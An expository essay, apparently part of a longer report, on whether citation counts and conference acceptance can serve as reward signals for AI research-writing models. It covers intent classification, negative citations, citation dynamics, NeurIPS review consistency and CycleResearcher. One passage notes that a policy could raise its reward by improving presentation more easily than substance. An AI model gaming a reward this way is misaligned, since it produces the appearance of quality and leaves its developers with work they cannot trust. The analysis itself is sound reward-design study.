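A plain citation count rewards a paper even for being criticised, so a developer could weight each citation by its intent, meaning what the citing author does with the cited work. How much this helps depends on how common each kind of citation is and how reliably a program can tell them apart.

### Four ways to sort citations

Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975), in *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations*, asked four questions about each reference in a set of physics papers. Does the citing author use an idea (conceptual) or a tool (operational)? Does the citing paper need the reference (organic) or not (perfunctory)? Does the citing paper build on the earlier work (evolutionary) or offer an alternative (juxtapositional)? Does the citing author accept the earlier work (confirmative) or dispute it (negational)? They judged about two in five references perfunctory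 and about one in seven negational.

Later schemes are lists of categories that a program can assign. *Automatic classification of citation function* (Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar, 2006) uses twelve categories, *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses six, and the commercial citation index scite uses three. The table applies all four schemes to invented sentences that cite the lie-detector paper, with Lee as its fictional author.

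| Invented sentence | Moravcsik and Murugesan | Teufel and colleagues | Jurgens and colleagues | scite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Several groups, including Lee's, have built lie detectors." | Perfunctory | Neutral | Background | Mentioning |
| "Lee's result made us ask whether models also represent doubt." | Conceptual | Motivation | Motivation | Mentioning |
| "We train our classifier on Lee's dataset." | Operational, organic | Use | Uses | Mentioning |
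| "We extend Lee's classifier to whole conversations." | Evolutionary | Adaptation | Extension | Mentioning |
| "Lee's method needs labels, whereas ours needs none." | Juxtapositional | Contrast in methods | Comparison or contrast | Mentioning |
| "We find the same accuracy as Lee on new subjects." | Confirmative | Support | Comparison or contrast | Supporting |
| "Lee's accuracy falls to 58% once we remove repeated statements." | Negational | Weakness | Comparison or contrast | Contrasting |
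| "Future work could apply Lee's method to images." | Perfunctory | Neutral | Future work | Mentioning |

Teufel and colleagues' other five categories are a starting point ("Our work begins from Lee's"), a similarity ("Like Lee, we read the middle layers"), a difference in results ("We reach 91% and Lee reaches 99%"), a claim to do better ("Our detector beats Lee's") and a contrast between two other papers ("Lee's method needs labels but Park's doesn't").

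The schemes in the last two columns each miss a distinction that matters for a reward. Under scite's labels, training on Lee's dataset is a mention, the same as listing the paper among several others. Under the six classes of Jurgens and colleagues, exposing the leaked data is a comparison, the same as noting a difference in method. A developer who wants to reward use and discount criticism needs both distinctions, so they have to combine schemes or write a new one.

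### Passing mentions

It's hard to tell from a paper which references influenced its authors, so Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked them. In their survey, 9,380 researchers rated how much 17,154 references in their 2015 papers had influenced their research choices. They rated the influence of 54% of the references as "minor", such as an added sentence in the discussion, or "very minor", meaning that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. Only about 15% of the authors contacted finished the survey, so the true share could be somewhat different.

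The authors also rated how well they knew each reference. The average answer was close to "well", which meant knowing the findings, the methods and some of the limitations. But at least a quarter of the answers were one of the two lowest options, which didn't include knowing any limitations. Authors rated their knowledge about one point lower on a five-point scale for references they found while finalising a manuscript than for those they found before starting the project. This may help explain why citations track soundness so poorly, since authors can hardly vouch for a paper if they don't know its limitations.

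The case for removing perfunctory citations from the count is weaker than it looks. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that citations to famous papers were more likely to reflect real influence. In their model, a reference with one citation has a 6.2% chance of being a major influence, compared with 15.6% for a reference with 1,000. On this evidence, perfunctory citations don't explain why famous papers have high counts, and removing them would widen the gaps between papers more than reorder them.

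Perfunctory citations might even make citation counts a more accurate measure of quality. *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* models authors who pad their reference lists with papers that support their argument, whether or not those papers influenced them. Allowing this raised the correlation between quality and citations, because some citations moved from a fixed elite to other good papers. This is only a model, but its starting point is plausible. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how researchers can't read everything and often use citation counts to choose what to read, which can lead to cumulative advantage.

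Citation counts also affect what researchers think of papers they have already cited. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of their respondents each reference's citation count and its rank within its field. This lowered ratings of overall quality by about 3 percentile points for references in the bottom half of their field, and made no substantial difference for those in the top half. The effect is small, but it came from a single line of text in a survey, and search engines display citation counts beside every result.

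### Criticism

Criticism is much rarer than passing mention. *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) examined 762,355 citations in the *Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists labelled 15,000 of them, and a program trained on those labels classified the rest. It marked 2.4% as negative, and 7.1% of the cited papers had at least one negative citation. A smaller manual check of mathematics papers found 1.7%.

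These rates depend on what each study counts as criticism. Catalini and colleagues counted any disagreement or inconsistency with earlier results, so an author who only reported a different result would count as a critic. *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, a study of research on face masks, excludes conflicting findings unless the citing author also criticises the cited work or says that others have misinterpreted it.

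Papers with negative citations had more citations overall, partly because a paper that is cited more has more chances to be criticised. A reward that subtracts points for each criticism would therefore penalise papers for being widely cited. The share of citations that are critical is a fairer measure. Catalini and colleagues also compared criticised papers with others of the same age and citation history, and found only a small decline in the criticised papers' citations, eight or more years after the first criticism.

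In extreme cases, most citations of a paper are critical. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 72.7% of 1,153 works citing the fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism did so negatively. Judged by citation count alone, this paper would be a great success. But most discredited papers aren't notorious. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) examined 238 documents citing retracted articles that still had more than ten recent citations, and found that the vast majority cited them positively. Similarly, only 12% of citations to studies that failed to replicate acknowledged the failure. The absence of criticism is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

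### How citations gave a weak claim authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced through the literature the claim that, in a disease called inclusion body myositis, muscles produce β-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they made when discussing it.

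Ten papers reported data directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory and had serious technical weaknesses. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, compared with about 2 each for the other six.

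Much of the distortion came from review articles. Greenberg followed chains of citations from paper to paper and found that 95% of the supportive chains ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data. Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. Three papers cited an earlier one as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Elsewhere, authors presented a hypothesis about the order in which damage occurs as fact, citing papers that had only proposed it.

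Weighting citations by intent would have made this worse. Of the 675 citations, 636 were supportive and 21 were critical, so the claim would have scored very well. The evidence against it was mostly in papers that hardly anyone cited, and a classifier can't count citations that authors chose not to make. A program that reads only the citing sentence would also miss a "confirmation" that misreports its source.

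Greenberg's case is probably unusually severe. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, which covers research on the chemical bisphenol A, finds that studies reporting harm were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies that didn't. It notes that an earlier meta-analysis, mostly of biomedical fields, found a similar advantage for statistically significant results. A bias of that size distorts citation counts far less than the one Greenberg found, but it favours positive results in every comparison.

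### How a classifier reads a citation

An intent classifier takes the citing sentence, sometimes with its neighbours, and estimates the probability of each class. In a typical modern version, a language model converts the passage $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$. The classifier has a list of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$ and calculates

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h(x))}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h(x))}.$$

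Training adjusts the weights, and usually the language model too, to raise the probability of the class that human annotators chose. A developer can instead give a general language model the definitions and a few labelled examples in its prompt. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tests open language models both with examples in the prompt and with further training.

Researchers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of a class's citations that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. In *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification* (2019), Cohan, Ammar and colleagues reported average F1 scores of 84 out of 100 on SciCite, which has three classes, and 68 on ACL-ARC, the six-class dataset of Jurgens and colleagues. Today's much stronger language models may well score higher.

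But these datasets can't show whether a classifier detects criticism, because neither has a class for it. SciCite, for example, sorts citations only into background, method and result. The datasets are also weak tests of other rare classes. According to *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025), ACL-ARC has 1,941 labelled citations, 72 of which are extensions, and a test set of only 139. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about five extensions, so missing one lowers the share of extensions found by 20 percentage points. This weakness matters as much as the missing class, because extensions are probably what a developer would most want to reward.

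Criticism is hard to detect partly because it is rare, which leaves few examples to learn from, and partly because researchers are polite. The immunologists labelled one sentence negative although it said only "our findings differ from those of Yan and colleagues", which could also introduce a harmless difference between two experiments. Catalini and colleagues suspected that criticism of theories and methods might be even subtler, so they compared the wording of negative citations across the sections of papers. They found no large differences, but they could only compare criticisms that their program had already detected.

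Criticism also often comes after the citation. An author might write, "Lee reports 99% accuracy. Many of the test statements, however, also appear in the training set." The first sentence contains the citation and reads like praise. Passages in the standard datasets average about 35 words, so they may leave out the second sentence. A current language model can read the whole paper and would probably catch the criticism, if the developer has access to the full text and can pay to process it for every citation.

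### An example with 100 citations

Suppose the lie-detector paper reaches 100 citations. Of these, 54 are passing mentions, 43 use, extend or compare with it, and 3 criticise the leaked data. Suppose also that a fairly good classifier flags 80% of the criticisms and wrongly flags 3% of the other citations.

| Kind of citation | Actual number | Expected number flagged as critical |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | 54 | 1.6 |
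| Use, extension or comparison | 43 | 1.3 |
| Criticism | 3 | 2.4 |

The classifier flags 5.3 citations on average, and only 45% of its flags are correct. It still gets 96.5% of all 100 citations right. A program that never flagged anything would get 97%, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here. If $p$ is the share of citations that are critical, $s$ the share of criticisms that the classifier catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

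$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

For 90% of the flags to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.3%.

Suppose a reward gives one point for each use, extension or comparison and none for a mention, and subtracts $w$ points for each criticism. With $w = 1$, the three criticisms remove only 3 of the paper's 43 points, which hardly matters. With $w = 10$, they remove 30, but false alarms remove another 29 on average. That average cancels when the developer compares papers with the same number of citations, but the random variation around it doesn't. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 1.7, or 17 points, so a heavy penalty adds a lot of noise to the reward.

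Averages over many papers are more trustworthy. If the classifier flags $k$ of 100 citations, an unbiased estimate of the number of criticisms is

$$\frac{k - 100f}{s - f}.$$

For the lie-detector paper this estimate has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so it can't reliably distinguish the paper from one with no critics. Across thousands of papers the random errors average out, but any mistake in $s$ or $f$ remains. The 2.4% that Catalini and colleagues found also came from a classifier. If that classifier caught 80% of criticisms, the true share would be 1.8% with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 0.5% with a false alarm rate of 2%.

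A better use for such a classifier is to find passages worth reading. Someone checking the lie-detector paper would have to read about five flagged passages, and would probably find at least one that mentions the leak. They could then compare the training and test data. One correct criticism is enough to show the result is unsound, however many authors praise it, but a weighted sum treats it as a small deduction.

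### Citations drafted by language models

All of this assumes that a person chose the citation, but researchers now use language models to draft text and suggest references. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that 55% of the references in short literature reviews written by GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, and a system that searches a database before citing should invent far fewer references.

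Invented references do little direct harm to citation counts, because they credit papers that don't exist and a program can discard any it can't find. A model's choice of real papers is a bigger concern. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) removed the references from recent machine learning papers and had language models suggest replacements. The suggestions were more skewed towards highly cited papers than the original references were, even after accounting for venue and year.

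If many authors rely on the same few models, their choices will also resemble each other more, even without any coordination. If the correlation between their errors rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the earlier formula for averaging judges implies that a large crowd would be worth about five independent judges instead of ten.

Language models may eventually make citations more informative. A system that read each paper it cited in full and checked the paper's limitations would know more about its sources than many of the authors in the survey did. But a citation count doesn't record whether the citing author, human or AI, read the paper. For now, a developer can train on citations made before 2023, when few authors had language models, but those citations don't cover research published since.

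## Comparing counts across fields and waiting for them to arrive

Raw citation counts make poor labels because they depend heavily on a paper's field and age. A developer has to choose a citation window, compare each paper with others from its field and year, and express the result as a ratio, a percentile or a matched pair.

### Window, field and year

Every paper needs a citation window of the same length. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) gives the example that if citations to 2010 papers are counted through the end of 2015, citations to 2005 papers should be counted only through the end of 2010. The window should also start in the month of publication. If a developer counts citations at the end of the following calendar year, a January paper has had almost two years to gather them and a December paper little more than one.

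Average citation counts differ even more between fields than between years. Biochemistry papers have roughly ten times as many citations on average as mathematics papers, so a mathematics paper with 10 citations has done better for its field than a biochemistry paper with 25. The usual correction divides a paper's count by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. If those averages were 40 for the biochemistry paper and 5 for the mathematics paper, their scores would be 0.63 and 2.

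A paper's score depends on how its field is defined. Suppose a paper applies language models to chemistry and has 20 citations. It scores 2 against a chemistry average of 10 and 0.5 against a machine learning average of 40. Broad fields mix areas with different citation habits, and Kale and colleagues use one scale for all of computer science. In narrow fields, a single paper can distort the average. If 50 papers average 10 citations each and one of them gains 1,000 more, the average rises to 30 and the other papers' scores fall by two-thirds.

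No choice of field width is neutral. Narrow fields also make the best paper on a trivial topic look as good as the best paper on a vital one, so the comparison reflects less of the importance that a developer wants to reward.

An alternative to dividing by a field average is to give less weight to citations from papers with long reference lists, since long lists are a large part of why some fields have more citations. This method doesn't require drawing boundaries between fields, but researchers disagree about whether it works better.

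Surveys need separate treatment in any of these schemes because they usually have far more citations than ordinary research articles and raise the average against which those articles are compared. A developer who wants to reward new ideas should remove surveys.

### Ratios, percentiles and matched pairs

Dividing citation counts by the field average preserves their skew. According to *Citation models and research evaluation*, the resulting ratios roughly follow a lognormal distribution with mean 1 and a log variance of about 1.3. The median paper therefore scores $e^{-0.65} \approx 0.52$, and about 28% of papers score above 1. A few extreme papers still dominate.

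Percentiles solve this by using only a paper's rank within its field and year. But they can't rank papers with the same citation count against each other, and such ties are common at the bottom. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2011), in *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*, found that 49% of Italian engineering publications from 2001 still had no citations at the end of 2008.

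Matched pairs also use only the order of the counts, and they don't need a field average. A developer can match papers more closely than any list of fields allows, for example by shared references and terms. But a pair gives less information than a percentile, because a mediocre paper can beat a weak match. Close pairs are also noisy, as the earlier calculation showed, and a paper on an unusual topic may have no good match.

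### How one paper gathers citations

None of these methods says how long the window should be. That depends on how citations build up, for which the best-known model comes from Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. They assume that a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to three things: the number it already has, its fitness, and an ageing curve that rises and then falls as the paper loses its novelty. The total after $t$ years is then

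$$c(t) = m\left[\exp\left(\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right) - 1\right].$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution again, and here it gives the share of the ageing curve that has already passed. The constant $m$ is the average length of a reference list, which Wang and colleagues set to 30. Each paper has its own values of the other three parameters:

- Fitness, $\lambda$, is how strongly researchers respond to the paper compared with others. It is not a measure of quality, because it absorbs anything that makes people cite the paper.
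- Immediacy, $\mu$, sets how soon the citations come. The paper collects the bulk of them in about $e^{\mu}$ years, so a lower value means a faster start.
- Longevity, $\sigma$, sets how widely they spread over time.

As $t$ grows, $\Phi$ approaches 1 and the citation count approaches $m(e^{\lambda} - 1)$. In this model the final count depends only on fitness $\lambda$, while an early count depends on all three parameters.

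### Two papers that change places

Consider two invented papers from the same field and month. Paper A describes a trick for training that year's most popular model ($\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.4$, $\sigma = 0.8$). Paper B describes a more general method that few groups can afford to run at first ($\lambda = 1.6$, $\mu = 1.6$, $\sigma = 0.9$). The formula gives these totals:

| Citation window | Paper A | Paper B | Label for the pair |
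|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 27 | 9 | A is better |
| 3 years | 37 | 18 | A is better |
| 5 years | 46 | 37 | A is better |
| 8 years | 50 | 62 | B is better |
| No limit | 52 | 119 | B is better |

Keeping only pairs with a large gap usually gives cleaner labels, but here it would do the opposite. At two years A leads by three to one, so the pair stays in the training data with a label that later reverses. At eight years B leads by only 24%, so a strict filter might drop the pair.

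Either label can be reasonable. A short window favours what *Professional and Citizen Bibliometrics* (2016) calls "transient" knowledge claims over "sticky" ones, and a developer may want that if the policy is meant to help with next year's experiments.

### Why dividing by age doesn't help

Dividing each paper's citations by its age instead of using the window doesn't remove the effect of age, because papers don't gain citations at a constant rate. Paper A's average falls from 13.5 citations a year after two years to 4.3 after twelve, while Paper B's rises from 4.3 to 7.0, although neither paper has changed.

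Kale and colleagues build their labels this way, applying fixed thresholds to papers from 2010 to 2024. They label 5 to 15 citations a year "medium" and about 0.3 to 5 "low". Paper A would be medium at two years old and low at twelve, and Paper B would be low and then medium. They balance their sample across years and labels, which makes it hard for the reward model to predict a label from a paper's date. But two papers with the same label may still have ranked very differently among papers of their own age. Basing the labels on percentiles within each publication year would avoid this problem.

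### How well early counts predict later ones

Reversals like this one matter less if they are rare. Abramo and colleagues compared rankings of 2001 papers at the end of each year with the ranking at the end of 2008. These are the correlations for three of the fields they examined:

| Field | End of 2001 | End of 2002 | End of 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
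| Applied mathematics | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

By the earlier formula for pairs, a correlation of 0.67 means about 73% of pairs are already in their final order, and 0.85 means about 82%. Abramo and colleagues conclude that two years is enough in fields such as physics and biology, that engineering needs three, and that mathematics takes longer.

These figures are inflated because the later total includes the early citations. Even if a paper's yearly citations were pure noise, its total after $t$ years would have a correlation of $\sqrt{t/T}$ with its total after $T$ years, which is 0.61 for three and eight years. This overlap doesn't matter if the developer wants to predict the eight-year total, but it makes a high correlation weak evidence that early citations predict citations after year three.

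Eight years is also a short window. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values* (2013) cites work by J. Wang that found low correlations between short-window counts and totals after 31 years, and even lower ones for highly cited papers. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and grouped them by the shape of their citation histories. After two years, papers in the slowest group had citation counts similar to those of the other papers. The group received only 7% of its citations in those two years, yet about 60% of its papers ended up among the most cited tenth of the sample.

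Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are not useful for evaluation, which seems too strong for this purpose. They included only papers with at least 10 citations in the first five years, about a fifth of what the journals published, so they couldn't test whether early counts separate these papers from the rest. The results are consistent with each other if early counts distinguish ordinary papers from ignored ones fairly well but are bad at identifying the few that will matter most.

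Some developers might add the journal's impact factor to make up for a short citation window. *Predicting long-term publication impact through a combination of early citations* (2019) finds that this helps noticeably only in the first two years or so. Adding the impact factor would also put journal prestige directly into the label, and prestige already distorts both citations and expert ratings.

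### Whether the model can shorten the wait

A developer could instead fit the model of Wang and colleagues to a paper's early citations and use the predicted final count as the label. They fitted it to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, and only 6.5% of the papers had a count outside the predicted range at 30 years. But a wide range can contain the actual count without predicting it closely, and a label needs a single number or at least a ranking of the papers.

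The model's single-number predictions are less impressive. *Citation models and research evaluation* describes a dispute in which J. Wang, Mei and Hicks found the model less accurate than assuming that a paper receives no more citations. Wang and colleagues replied that the fit needs constraints to keep it from following noise in the early data. Reia and Fontanari later gave the model ten years of citations, and it was more accurate than the naive assumption for most papers. The naive assumption was still more accurate for the fastest group, which made up 36% of the sample. For the slowest group, which contained many of the eventual successes, the model's predictions were off by about 40% on average.

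Guo and Suo (2014) argue in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"* that the model's derivation contains an error. If they are right, the curve can still fit citation histories well, but there is less reason to interpret $\lambda$ as fitness. In practice, the model also needs several years of citations before it can predict anything, so it can only improve labels for papers that already have that history.

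### Papers recognised late

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explain papers that take off decades later. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for such papers among 22 million. For each one they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year, $t_m$. If $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year $t$ and $c_t$ the actual number of citations that year, the paper's "beauty coefficient" is

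$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}.$$

A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily scores 0, and one that gets few citations for decades and then a burst of them scores in the thousands. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, rose sharply around 2002.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between papers recognized late and normal ones, and argue that late recognition is not exceptional. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) uses a fixed definition and estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years will qualify as sleeping beauties. Both findings can hold because mild delays can be common even if extreme ones are rare. Extreme cases therefore cause few wrong labels, but they may be the ideas a developer would most like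 a policy to learn from.

Waiting longer might not reveal them either if only one field's citations are counted. For about 80% of the 1,000 most extreme cases, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. The researchers best placed to judge the work when it appeared were mostly not the ones who later used it.

### Faster ageing in machine learning

Citations now peak sooner and fade faster than they used to, especially in computer science. *Citation models and research evaluation* attributes this to the growth of the literature, because the change disappears when researchers measure a paper's age by the number of papers published since. A paper's citations seem to fade after a certain amount of newer work has appeared, which takes half as long in a field that publishes twice as much.

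Machine learning has grown faster than most of computer science, so citations to its papers probably peak even earlier. A two-year window would then capture a larger share of a typical paper's eventual citations than it does in engineering or mathematics. It would also favour work like Paper A, which depends on a model that people will soon stop using.

### Too slow for the training loop

Even a two-year wait is far too long for reinforcement learning. Suppose training takes 1,000 updates, each of which needs scores for ideas the policy has just written. If the developer had to publish each batch and wait two years for citations, training would take 2,000 years. Leading AI developers release several generations of models within a single citation window of two or three years.

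Citations can therefore label past papers but can't score a policy's current output. The labels are also somewhat out of date. With a three-year window, a reward model trained in October 2026 can't learn from any paper published after October 2023. A shorter window allows newer papers, but their labels are less reliable. Tong and colleagues define impact as the citations a paper can expect over an unlimited future, yet one of their test pairs is two papers from July 2025.

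A developer can avoid the delay by training a model to predict citations from a paper's text. The model produces a score in seconds but inherits any flaws in the citation counts it was trained on. The developer can instead use a signal that arrives sooner, such as a conference's decision to accept or reject a paper.

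## Acceptance at conferences and journals

Acceptance looks like a better reward than citations. A conference decides on a paper within months; NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, took four months over its 2021 submissions. Reviewers also have to read the paper, whereas many authors barely know the work they cite, and NeurIPS reviewers don't see the authors' names. One way to test acceptance as a reward is to check whether a second set of reviewers would make the same decision.

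### Two committees for one paper

The organisers of NeurIPS have run this test twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, when the organisers picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeat in 2021, when they did not tell the reviewers that any paper had a second copy.

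| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers that the other accepted. The actual 2021 disagreement rate of 23% is slightly too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

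Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers involved about the split decisions, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. One committee might therefore reject the lie-detector paper over a flaw like its leaked data, while another might not notice the flaw.

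The two committees agreed least on which papers deserved talks or other special recognition. They picked 29 and 25 papers, and only 3 were on both lists. A developer who gives extra reward for such honours would mostly be rewarding luck.

There is no clear sign that decisions have become noisier as conferences have grown. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed between 2017 and 2025. The estimates range from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. They may be somewhat low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, where the true figure was 26.6%.

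### Score as quality plus noise

The earlier model of expert ratings, in which a score is merit plus random error, reproduces these results. Let $Q$ be the part of a committee's average score that any committee would share. If scores have variance 1, the correlation $\rho$ between two committees' scores is again the variance of $Q$. Each committee accepts the top fraction $a$ of papers, which are those with scores above $t = \Phi^{-1}(1-a)$. When the first score is $s$, the second is normal with mean $\rho s$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so the share of accepted papers that a second committee would reject is

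$$\frac{1}{a}\int_t^\infty \varphi(s)\,\Phi\left(\frac{t-\rho s}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)ds,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. In 2021 the two committees' final scores had a correlation of 0.586 and the acceptance rate was 22.7%. The formula then gives 49%, close to the observed 50.6%. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise the correlation to 0.74 if their errors were independent, and a second committee would still reject 39% of the accepted papers.

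Even so, acceptance gives fairly clean labels for pairs of papers. In this model, a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher $Q$ than a randomly chosen rejected one about 88% of the time. Most mistakes involve papers near the threshold. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found that 10,416 of 27,142 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 were within half a standard deviation of the threshold, and that ICLR accepted 47% of those. A developer can drop these papers, or train on average scores instead of decisions.

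The 88% isn't directly comparable with the 66% estimated earlier for citations in computer science, because that estimate used expert grades as the standard. The standard here is $Q$, which includes anything reviewers have in common, whether or not it has to do with quality.

### Why shared bias is worse than noise

Noise slows learning. If every pair's label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, labels still favour the better paper on average, but the signal is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. The developer then needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to learn the same thing, which is 1.7 times as many if 12% of labels are wrong and about 10 times as many if 34% are.

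More data doesn't correct a preference that reviewers share. Suppose they favour papers with long tables of experiments, even when the experiments add nothing. The two committees in a consistency experiment would both have this preference, so it would increase their agreement, and a reward model would learn it more precisely with every extra review. Cortes and Lawrence give the extreme example of committees that accept papers for having many references. These committees would agree perfectly and be wrong. They add that inconsistent errors can be preferable, because no type of paper is then rejected every time. A reward model doesn't have this advantage, because it applies the same preferences to everything the policy writes.

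Presentation is probably one of these shared preferences. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that overall ratings correlate most with reviewers' scores for contribution, followed by soundness. But *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) combines reviews from many venues and finds the strongest correlations for impact and clarity. Clear writing helps readers, but a policy can improve it much more easily than contribution or soundness.

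### Review scores and later citations

About seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 submissions' review scores with the logarithm of their citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

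The narrow range of scores among accepted papers explains part of this difference. If scores and log citations had a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers is lower, but only by about two standard errors.

Later data fit this reading quite well. Hoepner and colleagues found correlations among accepted papers of 0.12 to 0.19 at ICLR from 2018 to 2023, and 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. By the same calculation, these correspond to about 0.2 to 0.4 across all submissions.

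Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, report a much more favourable result, with correlations of 0.43 among accepted and 0.41 among rejected papers at ICLR 2025, counting citations over 17 months. But they sampled papers evenly across most of the score range, which tends to raise correlations, and the figures are based on 74 accepted and 34 rejected papers.

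Reviewers seem to miss some of the most influential work. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted. According to *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track for refutations, NeurIPS also rejected the paper on knowledge distillation that year. Distillation is now a standard way to train a small model to imitate a larger one. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that neither review scores nor acceptance at ICLR predicts how disruptive a paper will be, although its measure of disruption also comes from citation data.

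Authors may know better than reviewers which of their papers will be well cited. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), authors who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 ranked them, and these rankings identified well-cited papers better than review scores or decisions did. This could be partly because authors promote their favourites. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* shows that early citations predict later citations better than a paper's venue does.

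A weak correlation between reviewers' judgments and citations doesn't mean that reviewers judge badly, because they are supposed to check soundness, which citations measure poorly. We would expect a weak correlation if the two signals reflect different parts of quality. It is also a reason to use both, since their errors are less likely to overlap.

### Training a model to review

Four months is still far too long to wait for a reward in a training loop, so a developer has to train a model to predict what reviewers would say. The best source of training data is ICLR, which publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. NeurIPS keeps most reviews of rejected papers private, and journals seldom publish theirs, so a reviewer model will mostly learn the preferences of machine learning reviewers.

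Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, built such a system from two models. They trained the reward model, CycleReviewer, on 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024 and their reviews. It reads a full paper, writes several reviews from the harshest to the most favourable, and averages their scores. The policy, CycleResearcher, first learned to imitate 12,696 accepted papers. It then wrote three papers for each of several thousand reference lists, and CycleReviewer scored them. The best of the three, $y_w$, and the worst, $y_l$, became a training pair with the loss

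$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes paper $y$ from reference list $x$, $|y|$ is the paper's length, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Lowering the loss makes the policy more likely to write papers like the winner and less likely to write ones like the loser, until the gap exceeds the margin $\gamma$. Dividing by length keeps long papers from dominating. Weng and colleagues added a second term that keeps the winning text probable, because the output became repetitive without it. They then repeated the process with papers from the updated policy.

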